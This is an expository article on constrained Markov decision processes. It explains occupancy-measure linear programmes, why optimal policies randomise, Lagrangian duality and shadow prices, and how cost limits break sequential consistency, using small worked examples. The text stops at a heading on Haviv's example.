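# Constrained Markov decision processes for multiple objectives and why they violate sequential consistency

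## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what is sequential consistency?

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions in which each choice earns a reward and changes, partly by chance, the situation for the next choice. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds other quantities, usually costs, and sets a limit on each. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total of each cost within its limit. CMDPs are common in engineering. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the basic book on the subject, covers the case of a single controller that has to balance objectives such as delay, loss and throughput.

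Sequential consistency requires that if two plans differ only in what they prescribe after a particular event, and a decision-maker ranks the first plan higher at the outset, the first plan still ranks higher once the event has occurred. Ranking plans by expected total reward always satisfies this requirement. A constrained objective sometimes violates it, because the limit applies to an average that includes outcomes the event has ruled out.

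### Markov decision processes

At each step the process is in some state $s$, and an agent (the decision-maker) takes an action $a$. The agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action. A history is the sequence of states and actions up to the current state, $h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$.

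A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It covers every situation that chance might produce, including those that never come up, so it is not a fixed list of actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation, while a randomised policy gives a probability for each action. A stationary policy may randomise, but the choice depends only on the current state. Under a history-dependent policy, the choice may also depend on how that state was reached.

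A policy and the transition probabilities together determine how likely each history is, and therefore the expected total reward. There are three usual ways to define this total.

- Finite horizon: the process stops after $T$ steps, and the total is the plain sum of the rewards.
- Discounted: the process runs forever, and a reward at step $t$ counts with weight $\gamma^t$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$.
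- Average: the total is the reward per step in the long run.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) use the discounted total in their definitions. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) uses long-run averages. The question of consistency arises in all three settings, and the finite horizon is the easiest to calculate with.

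### Adding a limit

Write $R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ from the starting state, and $C(\pi)$ for the expected total of a cost $c(s,a)$ that accumulates step by step just as the reward does. The CMDP is the problem

$$\max_{\pi} \; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

where the number $d$ is the limit. With several costs there is one such inequality for each. A policy that satisfies all of them is feasible. The maximisation runs over every policy, including randomised and history-dependent ones. Notation varies a little. Szepesvári has no separate costs, only extra reward functions whose expected totals must reach a threshold, which comes to the same thing after a change of sign. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, put the limits on average costs rather than on totals.

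The inequality is an expectation constraint: it limits the average of the cost over all the branches along which chance might send the process, as judged from the start. A policy can therefore run over $d$ on some branches, provided it stays far enough under on others. (A limit of zero on a cost that is never negative is the exception. Such an average is zero only if every branch with positive probability costs nothing, so the limit amounts to a ban.)

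The constraints also take strict priority over the reward. Roijers and colleagues write that a policy that misses a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all, however much reward it earns. Feasible policies are ranked by reward. The formula does not specify how to rank two infeasible policies, since neither can be a solution.

Stating several objectives as constraints can be easier than weighing them against each other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. One approach is to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives, but the operator then has to say how many minutes of delay a kilowatt-hour is worth, and how many minutes passengers should give up to make a collision slightly less likely. Few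 operators would have those figures ready. They might find it much easier to ask for the quickest trips possible with an average energy use of at most, say, 4 kilowatt-hours and a collision probability below some small number. This request is a CMDP, in which the limit on collisions is also a limit on an expected total cost, because if a trip incurs a cost of 1 when a collision happens and 0 otherwise, its expected total cost is the collision probability.

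The claim that exchange rates are hard to name has decent support. Roijers and colleagues, drawing on decision analysis, argue that setting weights forces people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Their example is a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. The difficulty grows when the "designer" is a committee or a legislature whose members want different things. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on language models, likewise observes that users seldom give explicit weights.

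This is stronger evidence against weights than for limits. When weights are hard to give, Roijers and colleagues themselves propose computing a set of good policies and letting people choose. The better argument for limits is probably that a regulation, service contract or budget often sets them already. But even a limit implies an exchange rate between the objectives, which appears in the solution as a Lagrange multiplier. Most work on MDPs with several objectives still uses a utility function to combine them into a single number, according to Rodriguez-Soto (2026) in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*.

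### Bellman's principle

An MDP without limits has a very convenient structure, which Richard Bellman described in the 1950s. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total that any policy can obtain from state $s$. For the discounted total,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

In words, the best total from $s$ is the reward for the best first action plus the (discounted) best total from wherever that action leads. With a finite horizon, one can solve the equation backwards. At the last step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest reward. One step earlier, the values of all possible next states are already known, so one can again find the best action by comparing a few numbers. The calculation at $s$ uses neither how the process reached $s$ nor what would have happened on other branches.

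Chong and colleagues stress that the principle is an idea as well as an equation. The idea is that a policy that solves the problem from the initial state also solves it from every state reachable from there. Such a policy can still prescribe a bad action in a state it never reaches, but an ordinary MDP always has a uniformly optimal policy, meaning a single policy that is optimal from every starting state. Roijers and colleagues give the standard theorem that, in the discounted case, this policy can be both deterministic and stationary. With a finite horizon, the best action may also depend on how many steps remain.

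All of this relies on a policy being a rule that assigns a decision to each state. In *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) consider a manager who computes a fixed list of stock decisions in advance. If a disturbance then changes the stock, the rest of the list is generally no longer optimal, and the manager has reason to recompute it. A rule that assigns a decision to each stock level avoids this problem because it already contains the right decision for the new level.

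### Sequential consistency

Sequential consistency is related to Bellman's principle, which concerns optimal policies. Sequential consistency is a requirement on any pair of plans, optimal or not, so it is a condition on preferences.

Suppose two plans $\pi$ and $\pi'$ prescribe the same choices everywhere except after a history $h$ that has positive probability. A plan's continuation after $h$ consists of the choices it prescribes from then on and their consequences. Preferences are sequentially consistent if, for every such history and pair of plans, the decision-maker prefers $\pi$ to $\pi'$ at the start exactly when the decision-maker prefers the continuation of $\pi$ to that of $\pi'$ once $h$ has occurred.

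Expected total reward passes this test, and the reason takes one line. The plans agree until $h$, so they reach it with the same probability $p(h)$. They also earn the same rewards on the way to $h$ and on every branch that misses it. When one subtracts one total from the other, all of that cancels:

$$R(\pi) - R(\pi') = p(h)\,\big[ R_h(\pi) - R_h(\pi') \big],$$

where $R_h$ is the expected reward from $h$ onwards. (With discounting, a further positive factor appears in front, for any $\gamma$ above zero.) Since $p(h)$ is positive, the two sides have the same sign. The unrealised branches affect how much each plan is worth at the start, but they cannot affect which is worth more.

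Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, illustrate the issue with two agents. One agent solves the problem, acts, and arrives at a new state. A second agent starts in that state with the same model and the same goals. Both now face the same situation, so one would expect them to act alike. If they don't, the first agent's choice must depend on something other than what can happen from that state on.

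"The same goals" is ambiguous for a CMDP. In an ordinary MDP, the second agent maximises expected reward from the new state onwards, but in a CMDP it also needs a cost limit at that state. The most direct reading applies the same reward, cost and limit $d$ from the new state onwards. Chong and colleagues question whether a later choice has to be optimal for the same problem, or only for a suitably adjusted one. In *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) attach to each point in time a set of parameters, which may be the state alone or the state plus a constraint level. They call a policy time consistent if its remainder is optimal at every time for every value of those parameters, so whether a policy qualifies can depend on which parameters are included.

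The property is usually called time consistency or dynamic consistency. Carpentier and colleagues (2010) use both names for a property of optimal plans rather than of pairs, namely that the strategies that are optimal for the original problem remain optimal for all the later ones. The pairwise definition implies this one. If some other continuation were strictly better after $h$, then by sequential consistency, splicing it into the original plan would give a plan that was strictly better from the start, so the original could not have been optimal.

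Definitions of consistency differ. Shapiro's definition, quoted by Chong and colleagues, requires that decisions not depend on scenarios we already know cannot happen. Osogami and Morimura call an MDP consistent when an optimal policy stays optimal and feasible from every state it may lead to, and they warn that this condition is close but not identical to Shapiro's. In *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022) treat dynamic consistency as an axiom for rational agents with several objectives.

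### A small example

The following CMDP is small enough to solve by hand. Its layout is simplified from an example that Haviv (1996) used in *On constrained Markov decision processes* to show that a constrained optimum can violate Bellman's principle.

The process starts at $x$, where the agent has no choice. It then moves to $U$ or $Y$ with equal probability, at no cost and for no reward. At $U$ the agent again has no choice. At $Y$ the agent chooses either careful or fast, and then the process ends.

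| State | Probability | Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 1/2 | no choice | 0 | $u$ |
| $Y$ | 1/2 | careful | 10 | 0 |
| $Y$ | 1/2 | fast | 20 | 4 |

The expected total cost from $x$ must be at most 3. In the taxi example, $U$ could be a jammed road on which the car burns $u$ units of energy whatever action it takes, and $Y$ a clear road on which it can save energy or time.

A policy here comes down to a single number, the probability $q$ of choosing fast at $Y$. The expected reward from $x$ is

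$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12\,\big[10(1-q) + 20q\big] = 5 + 5q,$$

and the expected cost is

$$\tfrac12\, u + \tfrac12 \cdot 4q = \tfrac{u}{2} + 2q.$$

So in this CMDP the agent chooses $q$ between 0 and 1 to maximise $5 + 5q$ subject to $u/2 + 2q \le 3$. The agent has no influence on $u$, but both $u$ and $q$ count towards the same limit.

The agent has incurred no cost when it reaches $Y$, so the limit of 3 has the same effect there whether it applies to the whole history or only to future costs. Plans with different values of $q$ differ only after the history in which the coin leads to $Y$, and sequential consistency concerns such pairs of plans.

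## How do constraints and Lagrange multipliers trade objectives off?

In the small example, a single number $q$ describes the whole policy, and the reward and the cost are both straight-line functions of $q$. Most CMDPs are harder to optimise directly because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. If an agent turns left with probability $p$ and then speeds with probability $q$, the expected cost of speeding contains the product $pq$. The standard remedy is to replace the probability of each action in each state with a variable for how often the agent takes that action in that state.

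### From policies to visits

The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, p^\pi_t(s,a),$$

where $p^\pi_t(s,a)$ is the probability that this happens at step $t$.

Each visit to the pair $(s,a)$ earns $r(s,a)$ and costs $c(s,a)$, so

$$R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad C(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

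Both totals are linear in $\rho$. Some authors multiply $\rho$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries sum to one, as Szepesvári does in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. For a finite horizon, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) drops the discount and keeps a separate entry for each step, so each entry is a probability. In the running example no state occurs twice, so a single list is enough: 1 for $x$, 1/2 for $U$, $(1-q)/2$ for careful at $Y$ and $q/2$ for fast at $Y$.

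An arbitrary list of nonnegative numbers need not be an occupancy measure, since the visits to a state have to come from somewhere. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, then every state must satisfy

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \rho(s',a').$$

The left side counts the visits to $s$, and the right side counts the starts there plus the arrivals from other states. These flow equations, together with $\rho \ge 0$, are necessary and sufficient for $\rho$ to be the occupancy measure of some policy, a known fact that *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses to restate the CMDP. The problem then becomes

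$$\max_{\rho \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to the flow equations and} \quad \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d.$$

This is a linear programme: a linear objective with linear equations and inequalities, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. Its solution $\rho^*$ is a table of visits, and dividing each entry by the total for its state gives back a policy:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho^*(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho^*(s,a')}.$$

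If the total for a state is zero, the process never gets there and any action will do.

Let $u = 4$ in the running example, and let $z_c$ and $z_f$ be the visits to $Y$ with careful and fast driving. The programme maximises $10 z_c + 20 z_f$ subject to $z_c + z_f = \tfrac12$ and $2 + 4 z_f \le 3$. The cost constraint limits $z_f$ to at most $\tfrac14$, which leaves $z_c = \tfrac14$. The reward is then 7.5, and the policy is $q = \tfrac14 \big/ \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, so the agent should choose careful or fast driving at $Y$ with equal probability.

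The division produces a stationary policy. The CMDP also allows policies that use the whole history, but Szepesvári shows that for any such policy there is a stationary one with the same reward and cost. Applying the same division to the original policy's occupancy measure gives this stationary policy. The original policy's state visits satisfy the stationary policy's flow equations, which have only one solution when $\gamma < 1$. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure, and so the same reward and cost. This argument, like the rest of the linear programme, relies on a fixed starting distribution.

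### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The flow equations define a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, recall that its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner, which is why an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. A cost limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners along the cut. The optimum may lie at one of these new corners, between two deterministic policies.

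In the example, the polytope is the line segment from "always careful" to "always fast". With $u = 4$, always careful costs 2 and earns 5, while always fast costs 4 and earns 10. The limit of 3 falls at the midpoint, so a deterministic agent has to be careful every time and earns 5, while randomising would earn 7.5. The loss is larger with $u = 2.1$. The best policy then drives fast with probability 0.975 and earns 9.875, but a deterministic agent still earns only 5 because always driving fast exceeds the limit by 0.05. Szepesvári makes the same point with a two-state example, in which an agent that can't randomise can lose as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy.

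Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that if a problem with $M$ constraints has a feasible policy, it has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a nonrandomised stationary one. A nonrandomised policy uses one action per state, so with $|S|$ states this optimal policy gives positive probability to at most $|S| + M$ state-action pairs. For a finite problem, a counting argument shows why. A linear programme with $n$ equations has an optimal solution with at most $n$ positive variables, and here there are $|S|$ flow equations and $M$ limits. If the process visits every state, each state needs at least one positive variable, which leaves at most $M$ extra. The theorem also covers countably infinite state spaces, where this counting argument does not work. The running example has one constraint and uses one extra action,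 at $Y$.

A similar bound holds for long-run averages. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that if every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states, a problem with $K$ cost limits never requires randomising in more than $K$ states.

The agent can also do all its randomising at the start. Denardo and colleagues show that a single lottery over at most $M+1$ deterministic policies yields the same occupancy measure as tossing coins along the way. They also show how to list these policies so that neighbours differ in only one state. In the example, the agent could toss its coin at $x$ and commit to careful or fast driving before knowing whether it will reach $Y$, with the same expected totals. Feinberg and Shwartz show that, in a process that runs forever, some optimal policy stops randomising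 after a finite number of steps and is stationary from then on.

Even so, randomised decisions can be awkward in practice. Szepesvári mentions websites and self-driving cars, where someone may have to explain the system's decisions, and a random draw is a poor explanation. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder to compute. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. Eugene Feinberg proved this by turning the search for a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once into a CMDP. The states are the $N$ points, the actions are the links, and leaving the home point earns 1. A deterministic policy that returns home every $N$ steps earns exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and two constraints can force the total to equal that number. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary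 Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, find the best deterministic policy by mixed integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. This is workable for some problems, but harder than solving the linear programme.

### Putting a price on the cost

A different way to handle the limit is to let the agent exceed it and charge for the excess. With a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of cost, the agent's objective becomes the Lagrangian

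$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(d - C(\pi)\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. If the agent stays under the limit, $L$ increases by $\lambda$ for each unit below it. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and term. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so maximising $L$ over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$. We write $D(\lambda)$ for the maximum of $L$.

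For a feasible policy the added term is never negative, so $L(\pi,\lambda) \ge R(\pi)$. It follows that $D(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the best reward under the limit, whatever the price. Every price thus gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the price with the lowest one:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda).$$

The difference between this minimum and the true optimum is the duality gap. The gap is zero for a finite CMDP because the CMDP is a linear programme, and linear programmes have no duality gap. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves the result this way. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that the gap is also zero for the undiscounted total of costs, under appropriate conditions.

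Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, extend the result to continuous states and actions. They assume bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires a policy that meets every limit with some margin. Averaging the occupancy measures of the optimal policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of another policy, which meets the average of the two limits and earns the average of the two rewards. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, so each further equal relaxation adds at most as much reward as the one before. Together with Slater's condition, this concavity implies that the duality gap is zero.

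In the example with $u = 4$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(q,\lambda) = 5 + 5q + \lambda\,(3 - 2 - 2q) = 5 + \lambda + q\,(5 - 2\lambda).$$

The Lagrangian is linear in $q$, so its maximum is at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$, and $D(\lambda)$ is the larger of $5 + \lambda$ and $10 - \lambda$. The first rises with $\lambda$ and the second falls, so $D$ is smallest where they cross, at $\lambda = 2.5$, where both equal 7.5. This matches the linear programme's optimal reward, so the duality gap is zero.

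The result fails if policies must be deterministic. The dual stays the same, because the calculation of $D$ used only $q = 0$ and $q = 1$, but the best deterministic reward is 5, which leaves a gap of 2.5. The averaging step in the proof no longer works because the average of two deterministic policies' occupancy measures usually belongs to a randomised policy. However, *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves a zero gap for deterministic policies in continuous problems, under assumptions that make the set of attainable values convex.

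An optimal policy and an optimal price also satisfy complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^* \big(d - C(\pi^*)\big) = 0.$$

Complementary slackness means that either the policy's cost equals the limit or the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero. A limit that the optimal policy stays below does not affect the optimum, so relaxing it slightly gains nothing. Chong and colleagues use complementary slackness in a test for optimality. A policy is optimal if it is feasible, $\lambda$ is not negative, complementary slackness holds, and the policy solves Bellman's equation for the reward $r - \lambda c$. This is because such a policy $\pi^*$ satisfies $R(\pi^*) = L(\pi^*,\lambda) \ge L(\pi,\lambda)$ for any other policy $\pi$, and $L(\pi,\lambda) \ge R(\pi)$ if $\pi$ is feasible.

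The multiplier, which economists call a shadow price, is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit is raised. With $u = 4$ and a general limit $d$ between 2 and 4, the best policy has $q = (d-2)/2$ and earns $5 + 2.5\,(d-2)$. Raising the limit from 3 to 3.1 raises the reward from 7.5 to 7.75, a gain of 2.5 per unit. Once $d$ reaches 4, the agent drives fast every time, so raising the limit further adds no reward and the multiplier falls to zero. If the reward in the taxi example measures minutes saved and the cost measures kilowatt-hours, then a limit of 3 implies an exchange rate of 2.5 minutes per kilowatt-hour.

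### What the price leaves open

With $\lambda = 2.5$, driving fast at $Y$ is worth $20 - 2.5 \times 4 = 10$, the same as driving carefully. Every mixture of the two actions is therefore equally good, and the Lagrangian equals 7.5 for every $q$. An agent that knows only the correct multiplier has no reason to choose $q = \tfrac12$ over any other value. Only the limit determines $q$, through the equation $2 + 2q = 3$.

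Moving the price does not help. At 2.4, fast is worth 10.4, so $q$ jumps to 1 and the expected cost is 4, well over the limit. At 2.6, fast is worth 9.6, so $q$ drops to 0 and the agent forgoes a third of its reward. No price makes $q = \tfrac12$ strictly best. (Methods that learn the price by gradient steps can keep swinging between the extremes for the same reason.)

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, found this structure in problems with long-run averages and a single cost limit. As the Lagrange multiplier rises, the cost of the best policy stays the same or falls, sometimes in jumps. If a jump crosses the limit, they take one deterministic policy from each side of it. Both are optimal at the multiplier where the jump occurs, but one exceeds the limit and the other stays further below it than necessary. The agent then tosses a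 biased coin at each step to decide which policy to follow. The cost changes continuously with the bias, so some bias meets the limit exactly. Beutler and Ross warn against finding that bias by averaging the two policies' long-run behaviours, because switching between policies changes how often the process visits each state. Averaging does work in the running example, since the choice at $Y$ doesn't affect how often the process reaches $Y$.

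### What the price depends on

The multiplier of 2.5 depends on more than the choice at $Y$, where driving fast brings 10 more reward for 4 more cost. It applies only while the limit forces the agent to give up reward there, which depends on $u$, the cost on the other branch.

| $u$ | Best $q$ | Expected reward | Expected cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
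| 3 | 3/4 | 8.75 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 7.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 6.25 | 3 | 2.5 |

For $u$ below 2, the agent can drive fast every time without reaching the limit, and the multiplier is zero. For $u$ between 2 and 6, the limit binds, the multiplier is 2.5, and $q = (6-u)/4$. (At $u = 2$, any multiplier from 0 to 2.5 solves the dual, and at $u = 6$, any multiplier of 2.5 or more does.) For $u$ above 6, no policy is feasible. So as $u$ grows, the multiplier jumps once, from 0 to 2.5, while the behaviour at $Y$ changes gradually.

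Adding an option elsewhere in the problem can also change the multiplier, and with it the best action at $Y$, even when the rewards and costs at $Y$ stay the same. Suppose $u = 4$, and the agent can now cut its cost at $U$ from 4 to 1 by giving up 3 units of reward, perhaps by switching off the heating in the traffic jam. Saving a unit of cost then takes 1 unit of reward at $U$, compared with 2.5 at $Y$. The agent therefore takes the new option at $U$ with probability 2/3 and now drives fast at $Y$ every time. It earns 9, and the multiplier falls to 1.

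The starting distribution matters as well. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study how far the optimal value moves when it changes. They write the dual as a linear programme of its own, which in the notation used here is

$$\min_{W,\;\lambda \ge 0} \; \sum_s \mu(s)\, W(s) + \lambda d \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(s) \ge r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s')$$

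for every state and action. At the solution, $W(s)$ is the best total from $s$ when every unit of cost carries the price $\lambda$. The starting distribution $\mu$ appears only in the objective, so a solution for one distribution still satisfies the inequalities for any other. It therefore gives an upper bound on the optimal value there without a new calculation. Among the three kinds of bound that Tercan and Ozay compare numerically, this one is the tightest.

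As an example, we leave out $x$ and start the process at $Y$ with probability $p$ and at $U$ otherwise, with $u = 4$ as before. For $p = \tfrac12$, the multiplier is 2.5, $W(Y) = 10$ and $W(U) = -10$. For $p = \tfrac34$, these numbers give the bound $7.5 - 2.5 + 7.5 = 12.5$, which is the exact optimum because the multiplier is still 2.5. But the policy changes, and the best $q$ is now 2/3. The lower chance of a traffic jam frees some of the limit for fast driving at $Y$, though the road at $Y$ is the same as before.

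### Can one weighted reward replace the limit?

With the correct multiplier $\lambda^*$, the optimal policy of a CMDP also maximises the reward $r - \lambda^* c$ in an ordinary MDP, but solving that MDP may not recover the policy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic solution, while in some CMDPs, including the running example, every deterministic policy is suboptimal. Whenever the CMDP's solution has to randomise, many policies tie for optimal in the MDP, and their occupancy measures include a whole line segment. Solving the MDP may therefore return a policy that breaks the limit or one that leaves part of it unused. Szepesvári calls computing $\lambda^*$ once and then discarding the limit the scalarisation fallacy, where scalarisation means converting several objectives into one number.

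He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy wins as often as it loses, so one might as well always play rock. But an opponent who can adjust will then switch to paper. Only playing all three moves with equal probability leaves nothing to exploit. In the CMDP, the multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to the opponent. If $q = 1$, the Lagrangian is $10 - \lambda$, which falls without bound as $\lambda$ rises. If $q = 0$, it is $5 + \lambda$, which falls to 5 at $\lambda = 0$. If $q = \tfrac12$, the terms in $\lambda$ cancel, and the value is 7.5 for any $\lambda$.

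No weighting of the objectives can make $q = \tfrac12$ the only best choice at $Y$, and neither can any other reward defined on the same states and actions. The expected total of any such reward at $Y$ is linear in $q$, so over the interval from 0 to 1 it is either highest at an end or constant.

With the right weight on the cost, a weighted reward still gives the optimal value of the CMDP exactly. It can also single out the corners of the trade-off curve, which plots the best reward against the cost. With $u = 4$, the curve rises in a straight line from a cost of 2 and a reward of 5 to a cost of 4 and a reward of 10. Any positive weight below 2.5 selects the upper end, which solves the CMDP for a limit of 4 or more, and any weight above 2.5 selects the lower end, which solves it for a limit of 2. Paternain and colleagues state more generally that weights and limits trace out the same Pareto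 front, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve unless another gets worse. They add that the relation between a weight and the outcome it produces is not straightforward. In the example, the expected cost jumps from 4 to 2 as the weight passes 2.5 and is otherwise unaffected by the weight.

A weighted reward cannot select a point inside a straight segment of the curve, or hold the cost at a set level when the rest of the problem changes. With a fixed weight of 2, the agent drives fast at $Y$ whatever $u$ is, and exceeds the limit of 3 as soon as $u$ is greater than 2. With a fixed weight of 3, it is always careful, and gives up 5 units of reward when $u$ is small enough that the limit would have allowed fast driving. However, a fixed weight makes the choice at $Y$ depend only on the rewards and costs at $Y$, whereas under the limit the choice also depends on $u$, a cost that an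 agent at $Y$ will never incur.

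## Why does the best action change once the history is fixed?

In the running example, the agent can plan at $x$, before a random transition takes it to $U$ or $Y$, or it can wait until it reaches $Y$ and solve the problem from there, with the same rewards, costs and limit of 3. It faces the same choice at $Y$ in both cases, but the answers usually differ.

The earlier solution for the plan at $x$ fits in one formula:

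$$q = \min\Big(1, \frac{6-u}{4}\Big) \quad \text{for } 0 \le u \le 6.$$

At $Y$, driving fast with probability $q$ has an expected cost of $4q$ and an expected reward of $10 + 10q$. If the expected cost can be at most 3, the best choice is $q = \tfrac34$, which gives an expected reward of 17.5. This calculation does not depend on $u$.

| $u$ | Planned $q$ | Cost at $Y$ under the plan | Fresh $q$ at $Y$ | The plan, as seen from $Y$ |
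|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3/4 | exceeds the limit by 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3/4 | exceeds the limit by 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3 | 3/4 | optimal |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 3/4 | earns 2.5 too little |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 | earns 5 too little |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | earns 7.5 too little |

The answers agree only at $u = 3$. For any other $u$, the ranking of some pair of plans reverses between $x$ and $Y$, which violates sequential consistency. With $u = 4$, the plan with $q = \tfrac34$ has an expected cost of 3.5 at $x$, so it is infeasible and ranks below $q = \tfrac12$. At $Y$, both plans are feasible, and $q = \tfrac34$ ranks higher because it earns more. With $u = 0$, always driving fast is feasible at $x$ and ranks above $q = \tfrac34$, but at $Y$ its expected cost is 4, so it is infeasible and ranks below.

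Randomisation is not the cause. With $u = 0$, an agent that has to pick one action for certain plans to drive fast, and would choose careful driving if it started at $Y$. (For $u$ above 2, such an agent is careful either way, so fewer values of $u$ produce a reversal.)

A reversal requires the plan to exceed the limit on some branch. Suppose the plan's expected cost were at most 3 at both $U$ and $Y$, and solving the problem afresh from $Y$ gave a better continuation that also cost at most 3. The agent could have included that continuation in its plan at $x$, which would have raised the reward and kept the average cost at most 3, so the original plan could not have been optimal. In the table, the plan exceeds the limit at $Y$ when $u$ is below 3 and at $U$ when $u$ is above 3.

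### Cost already spent and cost on other branches

A limit can also become tighter simply because the agent has used up part of it. Suppose the process moves from $x$ to $Y$ with certainty, and the move costs 1. The plan at $x$ then has to satisfy $1 + 4q \le 3$, so $q = \tfrac12$. If the agent ignores this cost at $Y$ and applies the full limit of 3, it chooses $q = \tfrac34$, for a total cost of 4. Subtracting the 1 from the limit solves this problem, because the agent then has 2 left and chooses $q = \tfrac12$ again.

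In the running example, tracking past costs doesn't help because the agent reaches $Y$ without having incurred any. The whole difference between the planned $q$ and $\tfrac34$ comes from $U$. If $U$ costs nothing, the agent can incur a cost of 4 at $Y$ and still average 2. If $U$ costs 6, the agent must incur no cost at $Y$.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the same thing happens to a rover. "Partially observable" means that the agent has to infer the state from imperfect observations. The rover can drive through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A gives a higher reward, but it is rocky with probability 1/2, and rocks cause wheel damage with a cost of 10. The expected cost may be at most 5. A sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time reports whether tunnel A is rocky. The expected cost of tunnel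 A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports none.

These average to 5, so a plan to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor reports just meets the limit. In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues solve, this plan earns 12, and the plan that takes the B action at the outset earns 10. If the sensor then reports rocks, the rover has still incurred no cost, and recalculating from that point with the limit of 5 gives tunnel B. The original plan still sends the rover into tunnel A, at an expected cost of 8. That plan meets the limit only because the cost after the other sensor report is low. The optimal plan in this example is deterministic, and Ho and colleagues cite this as evidence that banning randomisation would not remove the effect.

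Limits on other quantities can have similar consequences. Osogami and Morimura describe a traveller who wants the shortest expected journey with a variance of at most 360 min². Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise, and the traveller finds out which at an intersection, after driving for 10 minutes. The best plan takes one road from there in normal traffic and another in busy traffic, and its variance is 358.5. But in busy traffic, the planned road takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 minutes otherwise, which gives an average of 86 minutes and a variance of 1,024. A second traveller who starts at the intersection in busy traffic, with the same limit, therefore has to choose a road that always takes 115 minutes. The 10 minutes already driven are constant, so they don't affect the variance. The two travellers choose differently because the first one's variance also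 covers the journey in normal traffic.

### Haviv's example

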